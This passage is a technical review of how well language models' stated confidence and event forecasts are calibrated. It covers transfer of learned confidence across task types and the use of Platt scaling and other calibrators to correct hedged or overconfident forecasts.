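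Models can also differ widely in calibration on the same questions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 83.8% and an accuracy of 83.8%. Many other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 99% to 100% confident but 56% to 72% accurate. When the task was to name a text's author, the Claude models were underconfident and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident. Lowering confidence because the task is hard would have improved DeepSeek's calibration but worsened that of the Claude models.

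## Confidence learned on one kind of question and tested on another

Researchers can train a model to predict its own accuracy. They collect its answers to many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the model until its confidence matches the marks. This usually works well on new questions of the same kind. On a different kind, the model may be right much more or much less often than it was in training, and its confidence has to rise or fall to match.

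### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, ran an early test on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They wrote CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task, each split into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. GPT-3 learned to state its confidence on tasks that mostly involved addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21%. They then tested it on two other groups of tasks. The first had questions with several valid answers, such as naming any prime number below 100, and GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%. The second had multiplication and division problems, which were harder for GPT-3 than the training questions.

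Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each sub-task and gave every answer the percentage it got right as a training label. If GPT-3 got 44 right, all 100 answers got the label 44%, including the 56 wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. For example, the correct answer to 10 × 10 might get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to write the label after each question and answer. The answers stayed fixed, so only the confidence changed.

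The table compares five sources of confidence for the same answers. ECE is in percentage points, and its bins hold equal numbers of answers.

| Source of confidence | Several valid answers: ECE | Brier | Multiplication and division: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, stated as a number | 16.4 | 0.220 | 19.0 | 0.155 |
| Fine-tuned, stated as a word | 24.0 | 0.290 | 10.6 | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuned P(True) | 38.4 | 0.337 | 7.1 | 0.117 |
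| Token probability, no training | 33.7 | 0.374 | 9.4 | 0.104 |
| The same number for every answer | 31.1 | 0.341 | 8.5 | 0.153 |

The number in the last row is GPT-3's average accuracy in training, and its two scores are enough to calculate the average accuracies. With $q$ for this number and $a$ for accuracy on the new questions, Yang and colleagues' formulas for constant confidence apply: $|a - q|$ for ECE and $q^2 + a(1-2q)$ for the Brier score. On the questions with several valid answers, $a = q + 0.311$, so

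$$q^2 - 0.378\,q + 0.030 = 0$$

and $q$ is either 0.26 or 0.11. The scores on multiplication and division fit 0.26 but not 0.11. GPT-3 was therefore right about 26% of the time in training, 57% of the time on questions with several valid answers, and 18% of the time on multiplication and division.

A model that kept stating 26% confidence would be 31 points underconfident on the questions with several valid answers. The model that stated numbers did better, but Lin and colleagues found that it was still underconfident because its answers were right more often than in training. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy can't be larger than the ECE of 16.4 points, so its average confidence must have been at least 41%. Its confidence rose by at least 15 points, while its accuracy rose by 31. GPT-3 also seemed able to state only the exact numbers it had seen in training, where high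 ones were rare.

When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, where accuracy was 18%, ECE on the questions with several valid answers rose from 16.4 to 40.7 points. Always stating the average accuracy on the training questions would have given 39.5, so the model's learned confidence was no better than a constant guess.

After the original training, it is less clear whether the model was overconfident or underconfident overall on multiplication and division. Some of the error was overconfidence, because underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE of 19.0 points when accuracy is only 18%. But the published scores aren't enough to tell whether average confidence was above or below accuracy.

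Token probability was also very underconfident on the questions with several valid answers, even though it involves no confidence training that could carry over from other questions. A likely reason is that the probability is split among the valid answers. A model that can name many primes below 100 may give each of them only a few percent.

### Predicting success before answering

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, from the same year, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The researchers called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

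For each training question, the researchers sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". An extra output added to the model learned to predict the label from the question. Its best possible prediction in this case was 20/30, so it learned to predict the model's success rate.

The first version trained only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The largest models were very well calibrated on new questions from that set. On the other tasks, the reliability diagrams (plots of accuracy against confidence) showed poor calibration and mostly underconfidence. A second version trained on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and Lambada, where the model fills in a missing word in a passage. Neither version trained on GSM8K's maths problems. The results are for the 52-billion-parameter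 model.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only version's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic because the scores didn't match how often the model was right. On Lambada it gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every answer.

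On GSM8K, the more varied training improved both measures, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Applying a correction that raised the first version's confidence to the second version would therefore have made it more overconfident.

### The training set's success rate carries over

Both studies suggest that a model learns a usual level of confidence, set by how often it was right in training, and takes that level along to new questions. If its success rate in training was $s$ and its confidence stays there, its signed gap on questions with accuracy $a$ is

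$$G = s - a$$

The model is then underconfident on questions easier than those in the training set and overconfident on harder ones. This is the hard-easy effect again, but now the training data determine where overconfidence turns into underconfidence.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem and the attempts with higher rewards become more likely. One of the methods they compared, a simplified version of the earlier CoCA method, has the model state its confidence before reasoning. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter model after training with this method. The last column is calculated from accuracy and ECE.

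| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems like those in training | 82.8% | 2.3 | 80.5% |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 19.0 | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 18.3 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 75.6 | 80.5% |

The calculation assumes that the model was slightly underconfident on the maths problems and overconfident on the rest. The Brier scores support this. A model that always states 80.5% would score 0.143, 0.273, 0.269 and 0.618 on the four sets, exactly the scores that Finlay and colleagues report. On the maths problems, this constant looked very well calibrated. Only its AUROC of 0.508 showed that it carried no information about which answers were right.

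Carry-over doesn't explain all of the 2022 results. The trivia-only version of P(IK) gave both high and low scores to trivia questions. If it had carried its average over to Lambada, the scores there would have been middling, but they were uniformly low. GSM8K is a clearer exception because it was harder for the model than the other tasks. Carry-over should have made the trivia-only version overconfident there, but it was mostly underconfident. Overconfidence appeared only after the more varied training.

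A possible explanation is that the predictor also learned what unanswerable trivia questions look like, and that long passages and word problems happened to resemble them. Its scores did depend on the text of the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

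GPT-3's confidence also reflected more than an average. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On the questions with several valid answers, its ECE was 31.2 points, compared with 24.0 for the confidence GPT-3 stated in words. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between trained confidence and accuracy on test questions, up from 0.04 before training. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while a probe read the trained confidence from the models' internal activity.

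So learned confidence seems to combine a default level with cues from the question. More varied training can help with both, since the model trains on tasks with different success rates and learns which cues hold across them. In line with this, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on a mixture of academic questions, maths problems and trivia, GPT-4.1-mini had better calibration and discrimination on medical and legal questions and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its accuracy hardly changed.

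### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues' method, has the model give one number for its confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. Training rewards the first number for being close to the share of attempts at the same problem that succeed, and the second for being close to 1 if this answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The results below are for the second number. "Before" means before calibration training, when the models had learned only the output format. The average confidence and signed gap are calculated from the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, for example, the smaller model was right 63.0% of the time. Its confidence averaged 81.3% when it was right and 54.0% when it was wrong, so its overall average was 0.630 × 81.3 + 0.370 × 54.0 = 71.2%. Gaps and ECE are in percentage points, and gaps are rounded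 after subtraction.

| Model | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy after | Confidence after | Signed gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Maths | 20.8 | 2.8 | 78% | 77% | −1 |
| 7B | GPQA | 41.9 | 9.3 | 38% | 43% | +5 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 27.6 | 8.2 | 63% | 71% | +8 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 72.0 | 29.6 | 5% | 35% | +30 |
| 30B | Maths | 13.7 | 2.2 | 82% | 83% | +1 |
| 30B | GPQA | 24.8 | 2.5 | 58% | 59% | +1 |
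| 30B | TriviaQA | 29.8 | 11.1 | 57% | 68% | +11 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 88.7 | 39.9 | 5% | 45% | +40 |

Training on maths alone reduced calibration error on all three sets of unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, confidence fell almost as far as accuracy. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA it fell too little, and the signed gap was about as large as the ECE, so nearly all the remaining error was overconfidence. Between the maths problems and SimpleQA, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by 73 points and its confidence by 43, while the larger model's accuracy dropped by 77 points and its confidence by 38. Even after calibration training, confidence fell only about half as far as accuracy, roughly the same ratio as for Michael and colleagues' eleven models on LifeEval.

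Finlay and colleagues report ECE but not average confidence for the models before training. Even so, the models were clearly overconfident on SimpleQA. Underconfidence can't add more to ECE than the model's accuracy, which was 5% for the smaller model, so at least 67 of its 72 points of ECE came from overconfidence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, made the problem worse. It pushed the larger model's confidence to nearly 100% on every set and raised the model's ECE on GPQA from 24.8 to 40.0 points.

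Most of the larger model's improvement on unfamiliar questions came from the second number. Its first number barely changed with the kind of question, averaging 93% on maths, 89% on GPQA and TriviaQA, and 88% on SimpleQA. The smaller model's first number fell from 75% on maths to 37% on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues had trained the first number alone for 400 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one, which might explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and design. For the larger model, at least, asking for confidence before the answer would have been a poor way to correct overconfidence.

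Good calibration on the kind of question used in training did not guarantee good calibration on other kinds. When the researchers swapped the two training targets, the smaller model's ECE on maths fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points, but it rose from 8.2 to 12.8 on TriviaQA and from 29.6 to 52.9 on SimpleQA. The maths results slightly overstate how well every method works, because the researchers used the same maths test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

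Other methods also transfer from maths. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate "companion" to judge the model's answers, and reports that the companion stays well calibrated when it moves from maths to factual questions. Agreement among sampled answers, which needs no training, had an ECE of 32.2 points in that comparison. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Within maths, this reduced underconfidence on the easier problems of MATH-500 and overconfidence on two harder sets, including MinervaMath, where ECE fell from 23.1 to 12.0 points. On three sets outside maths, it reduced severe overconfidence.

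These tests provide little evidence about the underconfidence that Lin and colleagues found on questions easier than those in training. In the CALIBER experiments, every unfamiliar set was harder for the models than the maths they trained on. A method that just lowered confidence whenever a question looked unfamiliar would have done well on all three.

### Between mathematics and code

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested transfer in both directions, and some of their test questions were easier than the training questions. Their method, CREDO, doesn't ask for a number. After answering, the model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and the researchers then compare the probabilities of two special tokens, $H$ for high confidence and $L$ for low:

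$$c = \frac{p(H)}{p(H) + p(L)}$$

Training moves $c$ toward the average of this answer's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the share of eight attempts at the same question that succeeded. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on either maths or programming problems and tested each version on both. The table gives averages over seven maths test sets or four code test sets and, for the trained versions, over three training runs. The untrained model stated its confidence as a number.

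| Test questions | Trained on | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Nothing further | 43.9% | 47.2 |
| Maths | Maths | 75.2% | 10.3 |
| Maths | Code | 56.0% | 11.7 |
| Code | Nothing further | 45.5% | 41.8 |
| Code | Code | 60.0% | 6.4 |
| Code | Maths | 50.4% | 13.8 |

Code training worked about as well on maths as maths training did, and the 1.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. But ECE on code was about twice as high after maths training as after code training. RLCR, an earlier method that rewards a model for stating a confidence close to the outcome, nearly matched CREDO on code when it trained on code, with an ECE of 7.5 points. After training on maths, its ECE on code was 22.8 points.

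Fan and colleagues don't report average confidence or the signed gap for these transfers, but carry-over can be tested using the accuracy and ECE on individual sets. The maths-trained model got 85% of new problems from its training source right. If its average confidence had stayed at 85%, it would have been well calibrated on the programming problems in HumanEval+, where its accuracy was also 85%, and about 45 points overconfident on DeepCoder, where its accuracy was 40%. Its ECE was lowest on HumanEval+, at 6.2 points, and highest on DeepCoder, at 17.8. The code-trained model showed no such difference, with an ECE of 6.2 points on HumanEval+ and 4.9 on DeepCoder. This pattern fits carry-over, but a much weaker form than in the 80.5% case, because the maths-trained model's average confidence on DeepCoder was at most 58%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE.

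The code-to-maths test includes easier questions, which the CALIBER tests lacked. The code-trained model solved 51% of new problems from its training source, 89% of MATH-500 and 27% of AIME 2025, a competition set. Keeping its confidence at 51% would have made it 38 points underconfident on MATH-500 and 24 points overconfident on AIME 2025. Its ECE was 10.9 points on MATH-500 and 14.6 on AIME 2025, so its average confidence was at least 78% on MATH-500 and at most 41% on AIME 2025. Confidence therefore moved in the right direction on both easier and harder questions. The MATH-500 result was unstable, though, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points across the three training runs, almost as large as the average error.

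## Forecasts of future events that sit too close to 50%

In the experiments so far, a model answered a question and gave the probability that its answer was right, whereas in forecasting the probability is itself the answer. A model might give a 70% probability that a central bank will cut interest rates by March. A set of such forecasts is underconfident if the probabilities are closer to 50% than the rates at which the events happen, a pattern forecasting researchers call hedging. For example, events given 70% might happen 80% of the time, and events given 30% might happen 20% of the time.

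### Hedging and leaning

Forecasts can also be biased toward yes or no. If every forecast is 10 points too high, the forecaster is biased toward yes, whether the forecasts are above or below 50%.

The average forecast minus the share of events that happened measures the lean, but it can miss hedging. In the example above, the errors cancel if there are equal numbers of 30% and 70% forecasts. To measure hedging, one first converts each forecast into confidence in the more likely outcome, so a forecast of 30% becomes 70% confidence in "no". The forecaster in the example is then 70% confident and 80% accurate. The table shows three invented forecasters, each of whom makes two different forecasts equally often. Gaps are in percentage points.

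| Fault | Forecasts | Events happen | Average forecast minus share of yes | Confidence minus accuracy | Platt correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.30 and 0.70 | 20% and 80% | 0 | −10 | Slope 1.64 |
| Lean toward yes | 0.40 and 0.80 | 30% and 70% | +10 | 0 | Intercept about −0.5 |
| Overconfidence | 0.20 and 0.80 | 30% and 70% | 0 | +10 | Slope 0.61 |

The two parameters of Platt scaling match the two kinds of fault. A slope above 1 corrects hedging by moving forecasts away from 50%, a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence, and the intercept corrects a lean. (The slope is one divided by the temperature.)

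The faults are harder to tell apart when most events don't happen. If nearly all forecasts are below 50%, a slope above 1 and a negative intercept both lower nearly all of them. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) used a test set where 83% of events resolved "no". They trained a calibrator partly on human forecasts and deliberately distorted those forecasts to measure the harm. For one model, pushing the human forecasts away from 50% slightly improved the Brier score, from 0.126 to 0.125, and so did lowering them all by 10 points. A better score after a push away from 50% is therefore good evidence of hedging only if forecasts improve on both sides of 50%.

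### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs that corrects for hedging. Ten agents, each running OpenAI's o3, search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements in their reasoning and searches for evidence to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor has high confidence in it. The last step is the correction, Platt scaling with a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) and no intercept.

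The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws yes-or-no questions from public datasets and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The system's Brier score was 0.1076, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.1110 scored by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market prices scored 0.1106.

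Alur and colleagues quote parts of o3's reasoning as examples of hedging. When asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later, o3 calculated that such a record survives a given week more than 99% of the time. It then lowered its forecast several times to allow for unlikely events, the last time from 98% to 97%. In another example, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, when the index had historically risen in about 61% of months. Cielo kept the record and the index rose, but a single outcome can't show that 97% was too low, and 60% was close to the historical rate.

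The comparison of corrections is better evidence. The table gives Brier scores on the 498 questions. For "same questions", the researchers corrected each forecast with parameters fitted on all the other forecasts. For "older benchmark", they fitted the parameters on a separate set of forecasting questions.

| Correction | Fixed at $\sqrt{3}$ | Fitted on the same questions | Fitted on an older benchmark |
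|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Without any correction, the average of the ten forecasts scored 0.1140. Extremizing combines and corrects the forecasts in one step, by averaging their log-odds and multiplying the average by a number $d$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat{p}) = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{logit}(p_i)$$

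With a single forecast, extremizing is the same as Platt scaling with slope $d$ and no intercept. With several forecasts, the two methods give slightly different results. For forecasts of 0.60 and 0.90, Platt scaling starts from the ordinary average, 0.75, and gives 0.87. Extremizing starts from the average log-odds, which correspond to a probability of 0.79, and gives 0.91.

Every correction improved the score. Linear regression did worst of the corrections fitted on the same questions, probably because a straight line steep enough to correct forecasts in the middle of the scale pushes those near the ends past 0 or 1. When fitted on the older benchmark, Platt scaling lost about half of its gain and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its gain.

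The score of 0.1076 may overstate the slope's effect, because it is also the score of the complete system, including the supervisor. The supervisor alone lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125, so if the Platt row includes it, the slope accounts for 0.0049 of the improvement instead of 0.0064. Extremizing can't include the supervisor, because it works on the ten separate forecasts, and it improved the score by 0.0055. Whether or not the Platt row includes the supervisor, most of the gain came from moving forecasts away from 50%. The largest improvements were in forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4, so a bias in one direction can't explain them.

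It is less clear why the forecasts were too moderate. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback caused this, and found that changing the prompt did little to help. But the superforecasters' median forecasts also improved with a slope above 1. Their best slope was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster.

Averaging forecasts can leave the result too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, see independent evidence, and each arrive at a probability of 0.70. Together their evidence justifies odds of $(7/3)^2$, or a probability of 0.84, but their average is still 0.70. The value $\sqrt{3}$ comes from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining the forecasts of several experts.

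### Where the same slope made forecasts worse

A slope of $\sqrt{3}$ turns a forecast of 0.70 into 0.81. The odds of 7 to 3 are 2.33, and raising them to the power 1.73 gives 4.34. Whether this helps depends on how often such events happen. If they happen with frequency $r$, a forecast $c$ has an expected Brier score of

$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2 = r(1-r) + (c-r)^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for any forecast, so only the distance between $c$ and $r$ matters. If the events happen 80% of the time, the correction improves the expected score from 0.170 to 0.160. If they happen 70% of the time, the original forecast was right, and the correction worsens the score from 0.210 to 0.223. The correction helps when the events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

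Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same slope to a newer forecaster, and the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They mainly wanted to make forecasts of related events agree with one another, and the fixed slope was one of the simple alternatives they tried. The increase is small, and they tested each alternative for significance against their own method, not against the uncorrected forecasts.

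| | AIA Forecaster | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Questions | 498, from July 2024 | 1,587, from May to July 2026 |
| Weight of prediction-market questions | 15% | 50% |
| Forecast corrected | Average of ten | Single run |
| Brier score before | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |

(An appendix in the 2026 paper calls the corrected forecast an ensemble mean, but the starting score of 0.1517 belongs to a single run. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417.)

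The switch from an average to a single run could explain the reversal. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model's runs give 0.50 or 0.90 at random. Their average, 0.70, is correct. The slope leaves 0.50 where it is and moves 0.90 to 0.98, which amplifies the random variation between runs and raises the expected Brier score of a single run from 0.25 to 0.27.

GPT-5.1's runs did vary a lot. The average Brier score of single runs exceeds the Brier score of their mean forecast by exactly the variance between runs. This difference was about 0.010 for GPT-5.1 and 0.004 for o3, so the standard deviations were roughly 10 and 6 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues also asked for the probability that each event would not happen, which should add up to 100% with the original forecast. Hedging alone would preserve this sum, for example by turning 80% and 20% into 70% and 30%. But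 the sums typically missed 100% by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs halved the typical miss to 11 points, so much of the inconsistency was random. Applying the slope increased the typical miss to 27 points.

The forecasts also seem to have been too high. When Yuan and colleagues multiplied every forecast by the same number below 1, the Brier score improved to 0.1498. A slope of $\sqrt{3}$ instead raises forecasts above 50%.

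There is therefore some evidence for both explanations, random variation and forecasts that were too high. It remains unknown whether GPT-5.1 hedges less than o3, because the model, the questions and the averaging all changed at once. Applying the slope to the average of ten GPT-5.1 runs would help separate these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues report that result only for the single run. The prompt is an unlikely cause, because it warned GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and left more for the slope to correct.

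Earlier studies found both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were typically overconfident. Qwen-32B, for example, gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened half the time. But when prompted for a narrative instead of a direct prediction, two Claude Sonnet models gave a 50% probability to events that happened 80% of the time.

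*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave models market prices and news. Most models gave events that went on to happen lower probabilities than the market did, and Claude Sonnet 4 was especially unlikely to give extreme probabilities. The lower probabilities could come from forecasts that sit too close to 50% or from a general bias toward "no". Telling which requires also looking at forecasts for events that didn't happen.

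### A separate offset for each source

If the direction of the error depends on the kind of question, a single slope and intercept can't correct every forecast. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a correction that varies by the source of the question. Murphy's forecasting system is an agent that searches the web in steps and keeps a written summary of the evidence together with a current probability. Across 400 ForecastBench questions from nine sources, it tended to be overconfident on those from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of international economic statistics.

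The underconfidence on DBnomics is weak evidence about language models, though, because in the main configuration a simple statistical tool produces those forecasts by comparing a series with similar past cases, without using the language model.

The correction adds an offset $\delta_s$ for each source $s$ to ordinary Platt scaling:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat{p}) + b + \delta_s\bigr)$$

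All sources share the slope $a$ and the intercept $b$. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, which keeps a source with few outcomes close to the shared correction.

An offset is an extra intercept, so it can correct a source's lean toward yes or no, but not hedging or overconfidence on both sides of 50%. For example, the overconfident forecaster in the first table gives forecasts of 0.20 and 0.80 that should be 0.30 and 0.70. An offset of −0.54 correctly lowers 0.80 to 0.70, but it also lowers 0.20 to 0.13.

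An offset can correct overconfidence if nearly all of a source's forecasts are on the same side of 50%. For example, if events forecast at 5% happen 10% of the time, an offset of +0.75 in log-odds corrects the error. Prediction markets may meet this condition because many of their questions resolve "no". On Manifold, another market in Murphy's test, 15% to 22% of the questions resolved "yes".

The measured gains were small. Murphy reports them on the Brier index, $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, where higher is better. The forecasts came from the open model Kimi K2.5, with and without the market's or crowd's forecast in the prompt.

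| Correction | Gain with crowd forecast | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Platt scaling | +0.72 | +1.48 |
| Platt scaling with offsets | +0.98 | +1.80 |

For a system with a Brier score of 0.090, a gain of 0.98 index points lowers the score to about 0.084. Most of the gain came from the shared slope and intercept, and the offsets added only about 0.3 points. Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in the study. If anything, the test was too favourable to the correction, because the calibrator could train on other dates of the same question it was correcting.

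Correcting forecasts that are hedged on one source and overconfident on another requires a separate slope for each source. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits a slope and an intercept for each group of questions, although the forecasts it corrects this way don't come from a language model. To avoid relying too much on small groups, it averages each group's parameters with the overall ones, giving the group's own parameters a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n is the group's number of past outcomes. That weight is a sixth for a group with 10 outcomes and four fifths for a group with 200.

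### A calibrator that reads the question

Dai and colleagues do not use predefined groups. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, from May 2026, is a one-billion-parameter language model that reads the question along with another model's forecast. It outputs a probability distribution over the event's true chance, and the mean of that distribution is the corrected forecast. Because the calibrator reads the question, it can raise a forecast of 0.70 on one question and lower the same forecast on another. Dai and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of past events and the spread of human forecasts on each question.

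The questions came from Polymarket and the forecasting website Metaculus. The 1,614 questions in the test set resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The uncorrected forecasts were overconfident, including those of Claude Sonnet 4, which had avoided extreme probabilities when given market prices and news. Platt scaling lowered that model's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, and the new calibrator lowered it to 0.125.

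Much of the improvement on this test set could come from learning that most events don't happen. Since 83% of the events resolved "no", a forecast of 17% for every question would score 0.141, better than any of the seven uncorrected general-purpose models. Dai and colleagues then applied the same calibrators, without refitting them, to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-32B, with ECE in percentage points.

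| Correction | ECE, main test | ECE, Kalshi | Brier, main test | Brier, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 9.7 | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 7.9 | 14.8 | 0.142 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.0 | 14.1 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.133 | 0.228 |

On Kalshi, Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the forecasts worse. Platt scaling here applies the slope and intercept to the probability itself, not to its log-odds. A likely reason is that both methods were fitted to data from the original platforms, where events rarely happened. After Platt scaling, 82.7% of the forecasts on the main test were on the correct side of 50%, about what answering "no" every time would achieve. On Kalshi, only 59.6% were, which suggests that "yes" was more common there.

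The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator improved both measures on Kalshi. However, the uncorrected forecasts in the main test were overconfident, so its success there is evidence that it can correct overconfidence. It has not been tested on forecasts that are too close to 50%, like those of the AIA Forecaster.

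## Calibrators fitted on one dataset and used on another

Platt scaling fitted to other platforms made Qwen3-32B's forecasts worse on Kalshi's questions. The same can happen in question answering when a calibrator is fitted on labelled examples from one dataset and used on questions from another. Yeh and colleagues measured this with MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions.

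Their system, RALC, rewrites an answer so it sounds as confident as it should. It measures the confidence of the original answer, corrects that number with a Platt map (a fitted slope and intercept), finds hedging phrases that convey the corrected number, and has a language model work them into the answer. Five open models answered each question 20 times, and the researchers measured confidence in three ways. "Wording" is how confident the answer sounds to a panel of three language models, all among the five tested. "Token probability" is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Agreement" is the share of the 20 answers that mean the same as the most common one.

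They fitted each map on the first 30% of a dataset, then tested it on the remaining 70% and on the other two datasets. The table gives the average reduction in the ECE of the final wording, using a version of ECE that allows for readers disagreeing about how confident an answer sounds.

| Confidence measure | Map fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
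| Wording | MMLU | 38.1% | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| Wording | SQuAD 2.0 | 21.9% | 43.4% | 35.0% |
| Wording | TruthfulQA | 21.9% | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Token probability | MMLU | 46.8% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| Token probability | SQuAD 2.0 | 23.5% | 50.6% | 61.4% |
| Token probability | TruthfulQA | 60.2% | 48.6% | 42.3% |
| Agreement | MMLU | 49.8% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Agreement | SQuAD 2.0 | 30.1% | 58.7% | 49.8% |
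| Agreement | TruthfulQA | 62.3% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

Every map reduced ECE on every dataset. That is less reassuring than it looks, because the models were overconfident on all three. These are the signed gaps before correction, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Wording | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72% | +4.9 | +22.5 | +17.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56% | +28.5 | +27.8 | +32.6 |
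| TruthfulQA | 49% | +36.0 | +22.9 | +32.6 |

No pair of datasets had gaps in opposite directions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a calibrator fitted on a dataset with overconfidence is used on one with underconfidence. The gaps are averages over five models, so a single model could be an exception. On MMLU, the wording's confidence was close to 78% for every model, while accuracy averaged around 72%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. A model with accuracy one standard deviation above the average would be underconfident by about 5 points.

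### When both datasets err in the same direction

Yeh and colleagues found that a transferred map did nearly as well as the target's own map when the two datasets had similar gaps, and worse when the gaps differed more. In their results on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, the transferred map removed 4 to 10 points less ECE than the target's own map when the gaps differed by about 15 points or more. When the gaps differed by less than 8 points, it removed anywhere from 4 points less to 7 points more.

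In five of the 18 transfers, the map from another dataset gave the larger percentage reduction. Yeh and colleagues explain that when the target's gap is small, its own labelled examples give only weak evidence about the correction, while a source with a large, consistent gap produces a stronger correction. That correction also works on the target if the model errs in the same direction on both datasets.

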